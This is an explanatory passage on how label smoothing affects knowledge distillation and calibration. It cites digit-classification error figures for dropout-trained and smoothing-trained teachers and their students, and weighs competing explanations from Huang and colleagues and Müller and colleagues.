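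Label smoothing can make a model a worse teacher for distillation even when it improves the model's own accuracy. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had an error of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. The same would probably happen with a language model, because a smoothed target gives "mass" and "banana" the same probability as alternatives to "weight", so a student would learn less from the model about which words are interchangeable.

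*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) argues that ordinary training separates similar classes poorly, so the benefit of smoothing the teacher generally outweighs the information lost.

The clustering is also hard to reconcile with one explanation of why smoothing helps fine-tuned models. Huang and colleagues suggest that label smoothing makes a model's internal features more varied, which would improve calibration on new data according to a theoretical bound they cite. Müller and colleagues saw the variation within each class shrink, although the bound concerns how independent the features are of one another, while the clusters concern how examples of one class differ. Huang and colleagues infer the added variety from other results and do not show it in their own models, so the improvement in calibration is much better established than the reason for it.
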